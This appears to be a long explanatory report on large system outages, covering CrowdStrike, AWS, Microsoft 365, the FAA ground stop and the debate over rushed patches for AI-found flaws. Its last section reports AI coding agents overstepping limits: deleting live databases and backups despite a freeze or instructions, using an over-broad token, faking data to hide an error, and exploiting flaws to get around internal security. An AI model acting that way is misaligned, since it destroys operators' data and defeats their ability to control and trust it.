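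Staging works best against faults that appear at once on nearly every machine, as this one did. If a file crashes only one computer in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 computers has a 90 per cent chance of showing no crashes. Staging can also miss a latent fault. CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The version with the missing input got through these stages because no data file yet used that input. CrowdStrike released the data files, one of which later exposed the fault, without staging. Data that a program reads in the kernel can crash a computer just as code can, even though the files are, as CrowdStrike stresses, "not code".

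### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

Within weeks, CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it. It also began testing every new set of patterns before release and sending out data files in stages, pausing between stages to look for problems. Customers can now decide when and where to install these files, although those who wait lose some of the speed CrowdStrike considers essential.

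Microsoft's changes also apply to other security companies. In June 2025, SecurityWeek reported that members of Microsoft's programme for antivirus makers had to release updates gradually, to one group of devices at a time, and monitor them. Microsoft also announced that in July it would begin a private trial of a platform that lets security products run outside the kernel, as ordinary apps do. CrowdStrike had said in 2024 that it moved functions out of the kernel as Windows added support for this, but that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could work without a kernel component.

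The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026 (Microsoft, *What's next*, 2026). The title of Cimpanu's bulletin, *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (2026), indicates that the move has only just begun. Maldonado's *Microsoft cierra el kernel de Windows a los antivirus* (2026) mentions dates for Falcon, its competitor ESET and Microsoft's Defender. Microsoft promises less reliance on kernel components, not their removal, and its announcement covers Windows 11, whereas the 2024 file also crashed servers.

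If all of Falcon had run outside the kernel in July 2024, the faulty file would probably have crashed Falcon but not Windows, and most computers could have downloaded the correction automatically. But every copy of Falcon that received the file would still have failed, leaving millions of computers without their main protection until the correction arrived.

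## Cloud outages that outlast their cause: Amazon in 2025 and Microsoft in 2026

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers still had it on their disks and stayed broken. An online service can stay down even when no fault remains anywhere in it. Other programs send it more requests than it can handle, and they send so many because it isn't answering them. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, gave the name metastable failure to an overload like this, which continues after its trigger has gone because the system's own responses sustain it. (Physicists call a state metastable if it lasts until something disturbs it enough. Very still water, for example, can stay liquid below its freezing point until somebody knocks the bottle.)

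The paper's examples are simplified versions of failures at Facebook. Metastable failures have caused outages of minutes to hours at large internet companies, in some cases without any broken hardware, wrong setting or software bug. The cause was often a feature that engineers had added to make the system more efficient or reliable.

### How an overload sustains itself

Retries are one such feature. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second and receives 280. The programs sending the requests wait one second for an answer and try once more if none comes. Then a network fault blocks all traffic for ten seconds. Every request fails and is retried, so when the connection returns, the database receives 560 requests a second, 280 of them retries.

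The database cannot keep up, and a queue forms. Once the wait is longer than a second, each program stops waiting before the database answers its request. The database still produces 300 answers a second, but they arrive too late to be used. Every new request therefore fails and leads to a retry, which keeps the load at 560 requests a second. Users get almost no answers, even though the network is working again and they never asked for more than 280 a second.

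If every request fails and every program retries once, r new requests a second produce a load of 2r. The database can handle that only if r is below 150, so a service that ran without trouble at 280 cannot recover at 280, or even at 200. If programs retried three times, the load would be 4r and the limit would be 75. In Google's example of retries, users were already asking for more than the server could supply, but here user demand stays below the database's capacity. The system would stay healthy in a load test that raised demand step by step up to 300.

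Bronson and colleagues call a system between the two limits "vulnerable". It works normally until something disturbs it. To keep a system with a demand of 280 from being vulnerable, the owner would have to pay for a capacity of 560, so companies have a strong reason to accept the risk.

The overload lasts because the database uses its capacity on requests that nobody is waiting for any more. Retries alone would not sustain it. If the database immediately rejected the requests it could not handle and answered the other 300 in time, 54 per cent of the 560 requests would succeed, and only 130 of the 280 new ones would lead to a retry. The load would fall to 410, then to 355, 323, 300 and finally about 280. Engineers can end the overload by holding back new requests, emptying the queue or stopping the retries. Repairing the network does not help, because the network already works.

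Haeberlen (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, sketches a simple model that can predict whether a system has such a state. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon, thought the work by Bronson and colleagues was important but said it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. Delta's trouble in 2024 supports his point, since its crew-scheduling backlog kept causing cancellations after the computers began to recover.

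Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, used public incident reports to study 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, ranging from small to very large. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business over the previous decade were metastable failures. Retries helped to sustain more than half of the 22 failures. The researchers also found that both the trigger and whatever keeps the failure going can either add load or reduce capacity. In the database example, retries add load and the useless answers reduce capacity.

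Companies usually publish such reports only after serious outages, so the survey cannot show how many overloads cleared up by themselves, but it is evidence that companies other than Facebook have had the problem too.

### Amazon's missing addresses

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computing from groups of data centres that it calls regions. Its northern Virginia region failed at 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October 2025, and the disruption lasted until 14:20 the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

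The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database service that many customers and many of Amazon's own programs depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which turns names into the numeric addresses of machines. DynamoDB uses a very large number of load balancers and changes them often, so Amazon had automated its directory entries. A program called the Planner wrote plans listing the load balancers to use, and another, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Amazon ran three independent copies of the Enactor in separate places so that updates would continue if one failed.

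That night one Enactor was unusually slow, and the following happened:

1. The slow Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. It was, but the Enactor then ran into long delays while updating other addresses.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
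4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans that are much older than the latest. It deleted the old plan that had just come into force, and with it every address in the entry.

Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process reaches a certain point first. Both Enactors followed their rules. The slow one had made its check correctly, but the result was out of date by the time it acted. This could not have happened with a single Enactor, so the redundancy that protected Amazon against one failure made another possible. The deletion also left the plans in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a new one, so people had to repair the entry by hand.

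DynamoDB's machines still worked, but programs looking for them got no address. Engineers found the empty entry after 50 minutes, but first had to get some of Amazon's internal tools working again before they could restore it at 02:25. By 02:40 customers could connect to DynamoDB. The entry had been empty for two hours and 37 minutes, 18 per cent of the whole outage.

### Twelve more hours

| Part of the system | Back to normal (Pacific time) | Time since Amazon restored the entry |
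|---|---|---|
| Leases on the physical servers | 05:28 | 3 h 3 min |
| Load balancers' connections | 09:36 | 7 h 11 min |
| Network settings for new machines | 10:36 | 8 h 11 min |
| EC2, with all limits on requests lifted | 13:50 | 11 h 25 min |
| Last of the Redshift databases | 04:05 on 21 October | 25 h 40 min |

Amazon rents out virtual computers through a service called EC2. Each physical server that hosts them needs a "lease" from a management program called DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM), which has to check on the server every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases gradually ran out while DynamoDB's address was missing. Virtual computers that were already running kept running, but Amazon could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

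When DynamoDB came back, DWFM tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before DWFM could complete them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Such a queue doesn't clear by itself once it is too long. Suppose, using invented figures, that DWFM can process 100 attempts a second and that an attempt expires after five minutes. It clears a queue of 20,000 in less than three and a half minutes. In a queue of 60,000, an attempt at the back waits ten minutes, so it expires before its turn, and a new one joins the back of the queue. If later renewals have to wait in the same queue, the servers at the front, whose leases were renewed, soon lose them again.

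AWS described DWFM's state as "congestive collapse" and said it had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying several things, the engineers limited incoming work at 04:14 and began to restart some of DWFM's machines. This emptied the queues, and all the servers had leases 74 minutes later. The failure closely resembles the database example, with leases in place of requests, and the same remedies worked.

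The next delay lasted longer. Every new virtual computer needs network settings before it can communicate, and the program that distributes them had a large backlog. This kind of backlog does not sustain itself, because it shrinks as long as work gets done faster than it arrives. The engineers still had to reduce the load to clear it sooner.

Meanwhile new machines were starting without working network connections, which set off another safety device. Amazon's load balancers rely on a program that tests machines and removes any that fail from service. Some healthy machines failed because their network settings had not arrived, passed the next test and returned to service, then failed again. This switching put extra load on the testing program and slowed it down. The delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more working capacity, leaving some customers with too little to carry their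 traffic. Engineers turned the failover off at 09:36, and the connection errors stopped an hour before the network settings had caught up.

Other services failed in different ways. Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. During the outage it began replacing machines but could not get new ones, which left customers' databases unusable until long after everything else had recovered. Amazon's customer support site moved to another region as planned. Its designers had prepared for the program that supplied account details to stop responding, but the program returned incorrect data instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

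Amazon switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when tests fail, in effect a circuit breaker on a safety device, and to improve its limits on incoming work by taking account of queue length. The most telling change is a new set of tests for DWFM's recovery. Amazon was already testing whether its systems could cope with their scale, but recovering from a lapse of leases across a whole region is a different task, which DWFM hardly ever has to perform.

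Engineers can look for such problems in advance. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combine queueing theory with simulations to predict which conditions make a service vulnerable. They presented the method in May 2025, five months before the outage, and Amazon hosts the paper on its research site. But their example is deliberately simple, and a company has to suspect the right part of a very large system before it can model that part.

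### A defect that was worse on better machines

On 12 November 2026, many customers of Microsoft 365, a package of office software, lost their email and much else for most of a day. The failure was in the gateway servers, which handle network traffic between users and Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

In July, Microsoft had prepared an update specifically for its gateways. It passed load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. According to extracts from Microsoft's preliminary report in Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), the update caused "lock contention" inside a Windows process, which used up the server's processing power and memory.

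A lock stops two processor cores from changing the same data at once. One core holds it and the others wait. If each request spends 5 per cent of its processing time holding the lock, eight busy cores need the lock 40 per cent of the time and seldom have to wait. Twenty cores need it all the time, so a machine with 32 cores can do no more work than one with 20. If the 32-core machine receives traffic in proportion to its cores, four times as much as the eight-core machine, it starts to fall behind at about 63 per cent of the load it should be able to carry. Waiting cores can also waste processing time by repeatedly checking whether the lock is free, while unfinished requests fill the memory.

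Microsoft admitted in the preliminary report that its load testing "tended to focus on weaker hardware with fewer cores". Lock contention can make software fail on a strong machine even when it copes on a weak one, although testing on weaker hardware is usually the cautious choice. Charles Lamanna, an executive vice president at Microsoft, said that the simulated traffic in its labs had also been unlike real traffic, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026). A staged release would probably not have caught the defect either, unless an early stage happened to include a rare combination of heavy traffic and missing servers.

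### What set it off

Microsoft published a preliminary report on 15 November and replaced it with a final one on 20 November. The two reports agree on the defect but differ on the events around it. According to the preliminary report, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat program, had failed over to the gateway that serves Exchange Online while almost 14 per cent of the gateway's server capacity was out of service. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that Microsoft attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the previous day.

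The final version, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance and adds a third condition, the daily peak in North American traffic. The outage began at 16:20 UTC (11:20 in New York and 08:20 in Seattle). The two explanations of the missing capacity may describe the same event. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) mentions that the system malfunctioned after a routine rerouting of traffic on 11 November. The final version is the better guide where the two versions conflict, because Microsoft had five more days to investigate. It is also less flattering to Microsoft, since a company can choose when to do maintenance.

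In Huang and colleagues' terms, the peak and the Teams traffic added load, while the maintenance removed capacity. With 14 per cent of capacity missing, each remaining server had about 16 per cent more work to do, even before the Teams traffic arrived. Microsoft says that the three conditions together were within its normal operating range and would have done no harm without the defect. But its calculation of spare capacity was valid only for servers without the defect, much as FirstEnergy's line ratings in Ohio were valid only where the ground beneath the lines was clear of trees.

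### Why failover spread the fault

When a gateway server stopped responding, the system automatically sent its traffic to the next healthy one. But that server had the same defect, which the heavier traffic exposed. It failed too, and the combined traffic moved to another server. Within two hours more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive.

The Microsoft outage thus combined a common-mode failure with a cascade. In the CrowdStrike case, the defect affected every computer that loaded the file, regardless of what happened to other computers. Microsoft's gateways had all had the same defect since July without failing, and most would probably have kept working on 12 November if traffic from the first gateways to fail had not moved to them. As in Google's example of overloaded servers, rejecting the excess connections could have kept email working for many users.

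### Why the usual remedies did not work

When engineers brought servers back into service, they immediately failed again under the traffic that had built up. A few servers returning while many users are waiting are more easily overloaded than the full set was before the outage. Microsoft normally restores servers automatically, but it had not designed that process for most of them failing at once.

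The other standard remedy is to undo the latest change. Microsoft can go back to an earlier version of a program, switch off a new feature, or stop a release that has reached only some of its machines. Lamanna wrote that none of these could quickly reverse a defect that was several months old. By November, engineers looking for a recent mistake would have had no particular reason to suspect the July update. Microsoft's engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour of that part of Windows, then install it on one group of servers after another. This took about 15 hours.

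365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report, says the disruption ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, after 23 hours and 50 minutes. Redmond (2026) writes in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that his own email began to arrive again sooner, after nearly 18 hours.

The outage was partly metastable. It continued through the North American night, long after traffic had peaked, and the backlog of traffic made servers fail again as they came back online. But the software bug was also still there, and Microsoft ended the outage by removing it. Since the bug did harm only under heavy load, Microsoft might have restored service sooner by holding back most users and letting them in gradually. This would have been difficult, because mail programs on millions of phones and computers keep trying to reconnect regardless of what Microsoft asks their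 owners to do.

Microsoft responded by declaring a "Code Red", its highest priority for engineering work. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) reports details that Reuters obtained from internal memos. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats because the data they needed was scattered across different systems. Lamanna said the outage had used up about ten years' worth of acceptable failures, which implies an allowance of nearly two and a half hours a year. The company now wants to resolve global incidents within an hour, partly by using more AI agents to find the cause.

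Faster diagnosis would be valuable while a failure is still spreading, since the gateways took up to two hours to reach their worst state. It would do less to shorten the time needed to write and install a fix. Even if an agent found the faulty code in five minutes, engineers would still face thousands of waiting connections for every server they restarted, unless they had also prepared a way to hold that traffic back.

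### Microsoft's denial that AI was to blame

Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was among the services that went down, but Microsoft said on 13 November that AI had not caused the outage. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* includes the denial in its headline, and Talk Fuse's *Microsoft restores services after global outage, rules out AI or cyber activity* (2026) reports that the company also ruled out a cyberattack. Microsoft made this statement two days before the preliminary report, when the investigation was almost certainly incomplete, but the later findings are consistent with it. An ordinary Windows defect, moved traffic and missing servers are enough to explain the outage.

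The denial concerns what made the servers fail on 12 November, not whether programmers used AI to write or test the July update. Lock contention would not show whether they did, because people were making that kind of mistake long before AI could write code.

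## The outages of November 2026 and the part AI played in them

On 13 November 2026, about four hours after Microsoft's email outage ended, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the country from taking off. The following Monday, many JPMorgan Chase customers could not log in to their accounts. The next day, CNN reported that the National Security Agency's classified internal network was down.

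Many people suspected AI. Some thought AI agents were attacking the systems, some thought AI had written faulty code, and others thought engineers had broken systems while hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found. US officials rejected the idea of an attack, and no public evidence has emerged that AI wrote any of the code that failed. There is some evidence that hurried fixes caused the failures at the banks and the National Security Agency (NSA), but none that they caused the ground stop.

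### The ground stop of 13 November

The FAA directs high-altitude traffic from 22 en-route centres. Their controllers receive radar data and talk to pilots over a network that the contractor L3Harris owns and manages. Parts of the network date from the 1980s. L3Harris has been replacing copper lines with fibre-optic ones, and at some sites it installs a device that translates between old and new equipment.

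FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December how the trouble started, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). On 21 October an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install one of these devices in El Dorado, Arkansas. He tried again on 13 November, not knowing that a fault in the fibre line was keeping the device from configuring itself properly. He forced the change through, which set off what Bedford called "a cascading event on a backup copper line", and signals flooded the network.

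*FAA leader to face Congress* (Funk, 2026) reports that the device sent out thousands of connection attempts. The FAA puts the rate at about 1,000 every four to five seconds, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). Modern equipment could easily handle that rate, but it destabilised the older parts of the network. At 17 of the 22 centres, radar and radio signals began to cut in and out, at times on the backup lines as well as the primary ones.

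The trouble began at about 15:30 Eastern time. *Nationwide Ground Stop*, the FAA's official account, describes the halt as a precaution. A ground stop keeps aircraft from taking off but lets those already in the air land. It is much like load shedding on a power grid, because with fewer aircraft in the air, a loss of radar or radio would endanger fewer people. The FAA's controllers could see that their signals were failing, unlike FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio, who never shed load.

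A second device, which L3Harris had installed in Amarillo, Texas, a few weeks earlier, also malfunctioned. The network became stable once L3Harris had blocked both sites, and flights resumed at 20:15. The flood seems to have depended on its sources, like Knight Capital's unwanted orders, rather than sustaining itself, like the metastable overload at Amazon. But nobody has explained publicly how Amarillo became involved. If the flood from El Dorado set off the Amarillo device, the failure had begun to spread between sites.

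### Who was at fault

L3Harris (2026) said on 30 November that the investigation had found an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent conversion of one circuit from copper to fibre. The company has asked "the router manufacturer" to change its software.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose Juniper business makes the new device, replied the next day that the device had worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it. According to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, HPE also said that it was not the manufacturer that L3Harris had asked for a software change. HPE's chief executive says the device is a simple bridge between old circuits and new ones, not a router. Cisco made the older routers, so L3Harris may have made the request to Cisco, but L3Harris would not say and Cisco has not commented.

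The two companies' explanations are compatible, because a device can work exactly as its installer configured it and still send more messages than the equipment around it can handle. The relays in Ohio also worked as designed.

Bedford blamed "a bad installation and a bad configuration" and a design flaw that L3Harris had not noticed until three elements combined at once. Judging by his testimony and L3Harris's statement, these were probably the faulty line, the forced change and the incompatible equipment. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) described this root cause as preliminary. On the eve of the hearing, the FAA's written account still said the root cause was under investigation. Kite's *FAA ground stop* (2026) reported that the FAA and L3Harris had begun testing the routers from both sites with help from Juniper, Cisco and the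 FBI.

Officials have stressed that L3Harris had installed 68 similar devices without problems, but that is too few to rule out a failure like this in one of every hundred installations. At that rate, there would be about an even chance of getting through 68 without one. Bedford says about 1,500 conversions from copper to fibre remain. If each needed such a device, the same rate would mean about 15 more failures. The FAA has paused new installations and, on devices already in use, switched off the function that caused the flood.

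Bedford and his superior, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, have a reason to emphasise the network's age. The administration was seeking 30 billion dollars for air traffic control days before the ground stop, and raised its request to 50 billion afterwards. Newer equipment might well have coped with the flood, although the flood began while L3Harris was installing some. Representative Hank Johnson told Bedford he was concerned that "we are beginning to confuse speed with progress" (Mitchell, 2026, *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic*). The Senate's aviation subcommittee scheduled its own hearing for 2 December, with Duffy as a witness.

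None of this involves AI. The FAA had recently introduced an AI-assisted traffic tool at airports around Washington, but *Banks, Flights, Spy Networks* (Gatz, 2026) found nothing in the public record linking it to the failure. Similar mistakes also happened before today's AI systems existed. In 2009 a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights.

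### Ten, twelve or twenty thousand flights

Burke reports nearly 10,000 cancelled flights, while *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026) reports nearly 20,000. The FAA counts 12,462 but cautions that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

The counts probably differ in part because they cover different periods. Cancellations continued through the weekend, since an aircraft stranded in Denver on Friday night cannot leave Boston on Saturday morning. A count that ends on Friday misses those later cancellations, but a longer one also includes flights that airlines would have cancelled anyway because of bad weather or a broken part. If airlines cancel 300 flights on an ordinary day, a four-day count includes about 1,200 that had nothing to do with the ground stop. Some reports also count "affected" flights, which can include delays.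 We can't tell which figure is best without knowing the period and definition behind each, although the FAA's at least comes with a warning about what it includes.

### The banks and the NSA

JPMorgan Chase's customers spent much of 16 November unable to log in or move money. The bank blamed a software bug in computers it runs itself rather than rents from a cloud company. Customers of Wells Fargo, Capital One, Bank of America and U.S. Bank also reported trouble. According to Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Chase said its bug had delayed transactions involving other banks. Those delays may account for some of the reports. It is unclear whether the other banks had failures of their own.

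The NSA said it had suffered a "temporary degradation" during scheduled routine maintenance and that its mission-critical capabilities had kept working. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) notes that the NSA did not mention AI.

The explanation about rushed security fixes comes mainly from Congress. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, responded to public concern on 17 November in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026). He argued that AI was finding flaws in so many systems so quickly that organisations felt pressed to install fixes all at once, on systems not built for that pace. He called this assessment preliminary and did not name any of the systems. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that Warner's spokesperson linked botched patches to the NSA outage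 and the "banking outages".

The Washington Sun, citing three people familiar with the talks, reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress the same thing. Stanciuc (2026) summarised the report in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* but noted that her publication had not independently verified it.

The newspaper and Warner's office may not be independent sources. Warner's committee oversees the NSA, so his staff could have heard the explanation in the same private talks. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, overstates this evidence, because neither JPMorgan Chase nor the NSA has said so publicly.

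| Outage | The organisation's public explanation | Evidence of rushed fixes for AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Apple iCloud, 10 November | None | None |
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | A defect from July, heavy traffic and missing servers | None |
| FAA, 13 November | Bad installation and a design flaw | None |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug in its own systems | Warner's office and unnamed sources |
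| NSA, reported 17 November | Trouble during scheduled maintenance | Warner's office and unnamed sources |

The public and private explanations could both be true. A faulty patch is a software bug, and engineers often install patches during scheduled maintenance. But software bugs have many other causes, and "scheduled routine maintenance" does not sound rushed.

Other officials disagreed about how much the outages had in common. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin first suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing. The next day he said new technology was overwhelming very old computers, and he was 98 per cent certain there had been no cyberattack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "no evidence" that the incidents were connected (Hagstrom, 2026, *Top Dem senator says AI is contributing to outages*). Rubio's statement is easier to reconcile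 with Warner's than the headlines suggested, because Warner did not claim that one outage had caused another, and organisations under the same pressure can make unrelated mistakes.

### From a discovered flaw to an outage

Warner's explanation has several steps, and the evidence is better for the early ones. The first is that AI models find security flaws much faster than people used to. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, a record, up from about 170 a year earlier.

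Organisations have to fix flaws quickly because attackers have similar tools. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers were using ARTEX, an AI-powered tool for testing a system's defences, to automate attacks. Some attackers had gained privileged access in under three hours. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on flaws exposed by Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic.

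Testing also suffers. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini, "We don't always have time to fully test every update". David Woods, who studied the engineering of complex systems at Ohio State University, told Walker that organisations are cutting out cross-checks and stress tests to make their systems faster and cheaper, which they could do with or without AI.

In the last step, a poorly tested patch breaks something else. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini this might happen because a model can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else depends on the faulty code, and the person who approves the fix may see only the model's recommendation.

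The more fixes an organisation installs, the more likely it is to suffer an outage. If each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, an organisation that installs 170 fixes a month has a 1.7 per cent chance of at least one such outage that month. With 1,400 fixes, the chance is 13 per cent, or 24 per cent if hurried testing doubles the risk of each fix. Fixes can also clash with one another, and the number of possible pairs rises from about 14,000 with 170 fixes to nearly 980,000 with 1,400. The true increase in risk is smaller, because no organisation uses every Microsoft product and many fixes arrive in packages that Microsoft has already tested.

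Several people in the industry think the last step has already happened. Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that some of the recent outages were "a consequence of a deluge of patches". He did not say which ones, and his company sells protection against attacks. Nobody has publicly identified a patch that brought down a bank or the NSA's network. To settle the matter, a bank or the NSA would have to say which change caused its outage, whether it was meant to fix a flaw that AI had found, and what testing its staff had skipped. A bank might eventually publish those details, but the NSA probably won't.

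Even if patches did cause these outages, organisations might still be right to install them quickly. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than a collapse. Deciding how long to delay a fix is harder when attackers can exploit the flaw the same day than it was for CrowdStrike's routine file of July 2024. The right delay depends on how likely an attack is compared with a bad patch. Steinhauer expects the number of fixes to peak and then fall as engineers repair the underlying code. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that officials and AI experts expect the disruption to last for months.

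### Coincidence and the Downdetector figures

Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were cascading failures, "a decades-old phenomenon", and had nothing to do with AI-written code. Such failures are that old, as the blackout of 1965 shows, but a cascade needs a trigger, and Warner was talking about triggers. Hurried patches could set off the same kind of cascade more often. Fong-Jones answers him more directly by saying that the incidents have very little in common, which is certainly true of the FAA's new device and Microsoft's July update.

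The security technologist Bruce Schneier doubts that the outages form a pattern. He told Walker that people see patterns whether or not they exist, and tend to interpret coincidences as conspiracies. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites a similar view from John Herrman of New York magazine, who thinks the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence" but expects outages to become routine.

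Data from Downdetector, a website where people report trouble with online services, give the sceptics some support. It received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year, but recorded only three major outages over the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five. Reports can rise without more outages because one failure at a service as widely used as Microsoft 365 can produce a huge number of them, and news coverage may prompt more people to report problems.

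Clusters also happen by chance more often than most people expect. If major outages occur independently at an average of five every 30 days, about 11 per cent of weeks will contain three or more, which is about six weeks a year. About a quarter of months will contain three or fewer.

The low monthly count is only weak evidence against Warner's explanation. If patches were already breaking many large services, there should have been more major outages than usual. But a small increase would not be visible in 30 days of data, and Downdetector would not pick up a failure on the NSA's classified network.

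## AI agents inside automated systems: incidents and experiments

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or placing orders, as well as producing text. No investigator has publicly blamed an agent for any of the November outages. Agents have damaged live systems on other occasions, in most cases by deleting a single company's data. What many agents might do together is much less certain, because almost all the evidence comes from experiments and mathematical models.

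### Deleted databases

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. A "code and action freeze" was supposed to prevent changes to his live system, but according to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a register of AI incidents, adds that the agent made up data to cover the error. Most of the story comes from Lemkin's own social media posts.

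The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent could still change the live database. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run commands without authorisation. Such replies are weak evidence of what went wrong. These agents run on language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, and these can produce a plausible explanation of an action whether or not the explanation is true.

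Press reports have also linked an interruption of an Amazon service to Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. Amazon disputed the link. It has an interest in the question because it sells Kiro, but it also has the records that would settle it.

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses use to manage their work. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live database and all the backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS and its customers then had a 30-hour outage. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

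Gizmochina reports that while searching through PocketOS's code, the agent found a token, which is a kind of password for programs, in a separate file. The token was meant for limited jobs such as managing web addresses, but it gave almost unlimited control. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held both the database and its backups. The latest usable copy elsewhere was about three months old.

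Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them. It is fair to blame both the agent, for ignoring its instructions, and the people who left a powerful token within its reach and kept the backups in the same place as the original data. A token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion, and a recent backup stored elsewhere would have reduced it to a nuisance.

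Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not correctly distinguish the real parts of the system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course material, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon's support staff helped him recover the data. Grigorev mostly blamed himself, writing that he had "over-relied" on the agent by letting it both prepare and carry out the changes. An ordinary clean-up program with the same wrong information might have done the same damage.

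In the latest case, from October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

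These failures resemble Knight Capital's more than the Ohio blackout. The harm was fast, but it stopped when the agent stopped, and there is no sign that it made other companies' systems fail. The cases are a poor guide to how often agents do this, because people post about a deleted database, not about the thousands of commands that worked. Engineers delete databases by mistake too, and comparing their error rate with that of agents would require counting the mistakes and the commands for both.

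### When agents do the repairs

Giving an AI agent power over a live system is most tempting when the system is failing, because an overload can spread through a whole service before an engineer responds to the alert, while an agent can start at once. The software engineer Boris Tane argues that agents should respond first to every alert and call a person only when they cannot solve the problem. He has founded a company based on this idea.

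In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about failures in software systems, expects that letting AI agents make repairs without asking will work in many cases and then, one day, go badly wrong. In his scenario, an unusually complicated fault occurs at a company that has given its agents this permission. Instead of calling a person, the agents try to fix the fault and make it worse. When people step in, they have to understand both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agents, and everything the agents have done since. The agents may still be making changes while people try to undo the earlier ones.

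People make outages worse too, as Knight's staff did when they removed the new code, but they knew what they had just changed and roughly why. Hochstein worries that agents do things no colleague would do, so experience with colleagues is little help in guessing what an agent has done. He cites an OpenAI talk about security incidents at the company and at Hugging Face, another AI company, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get around internal security and finish their work.

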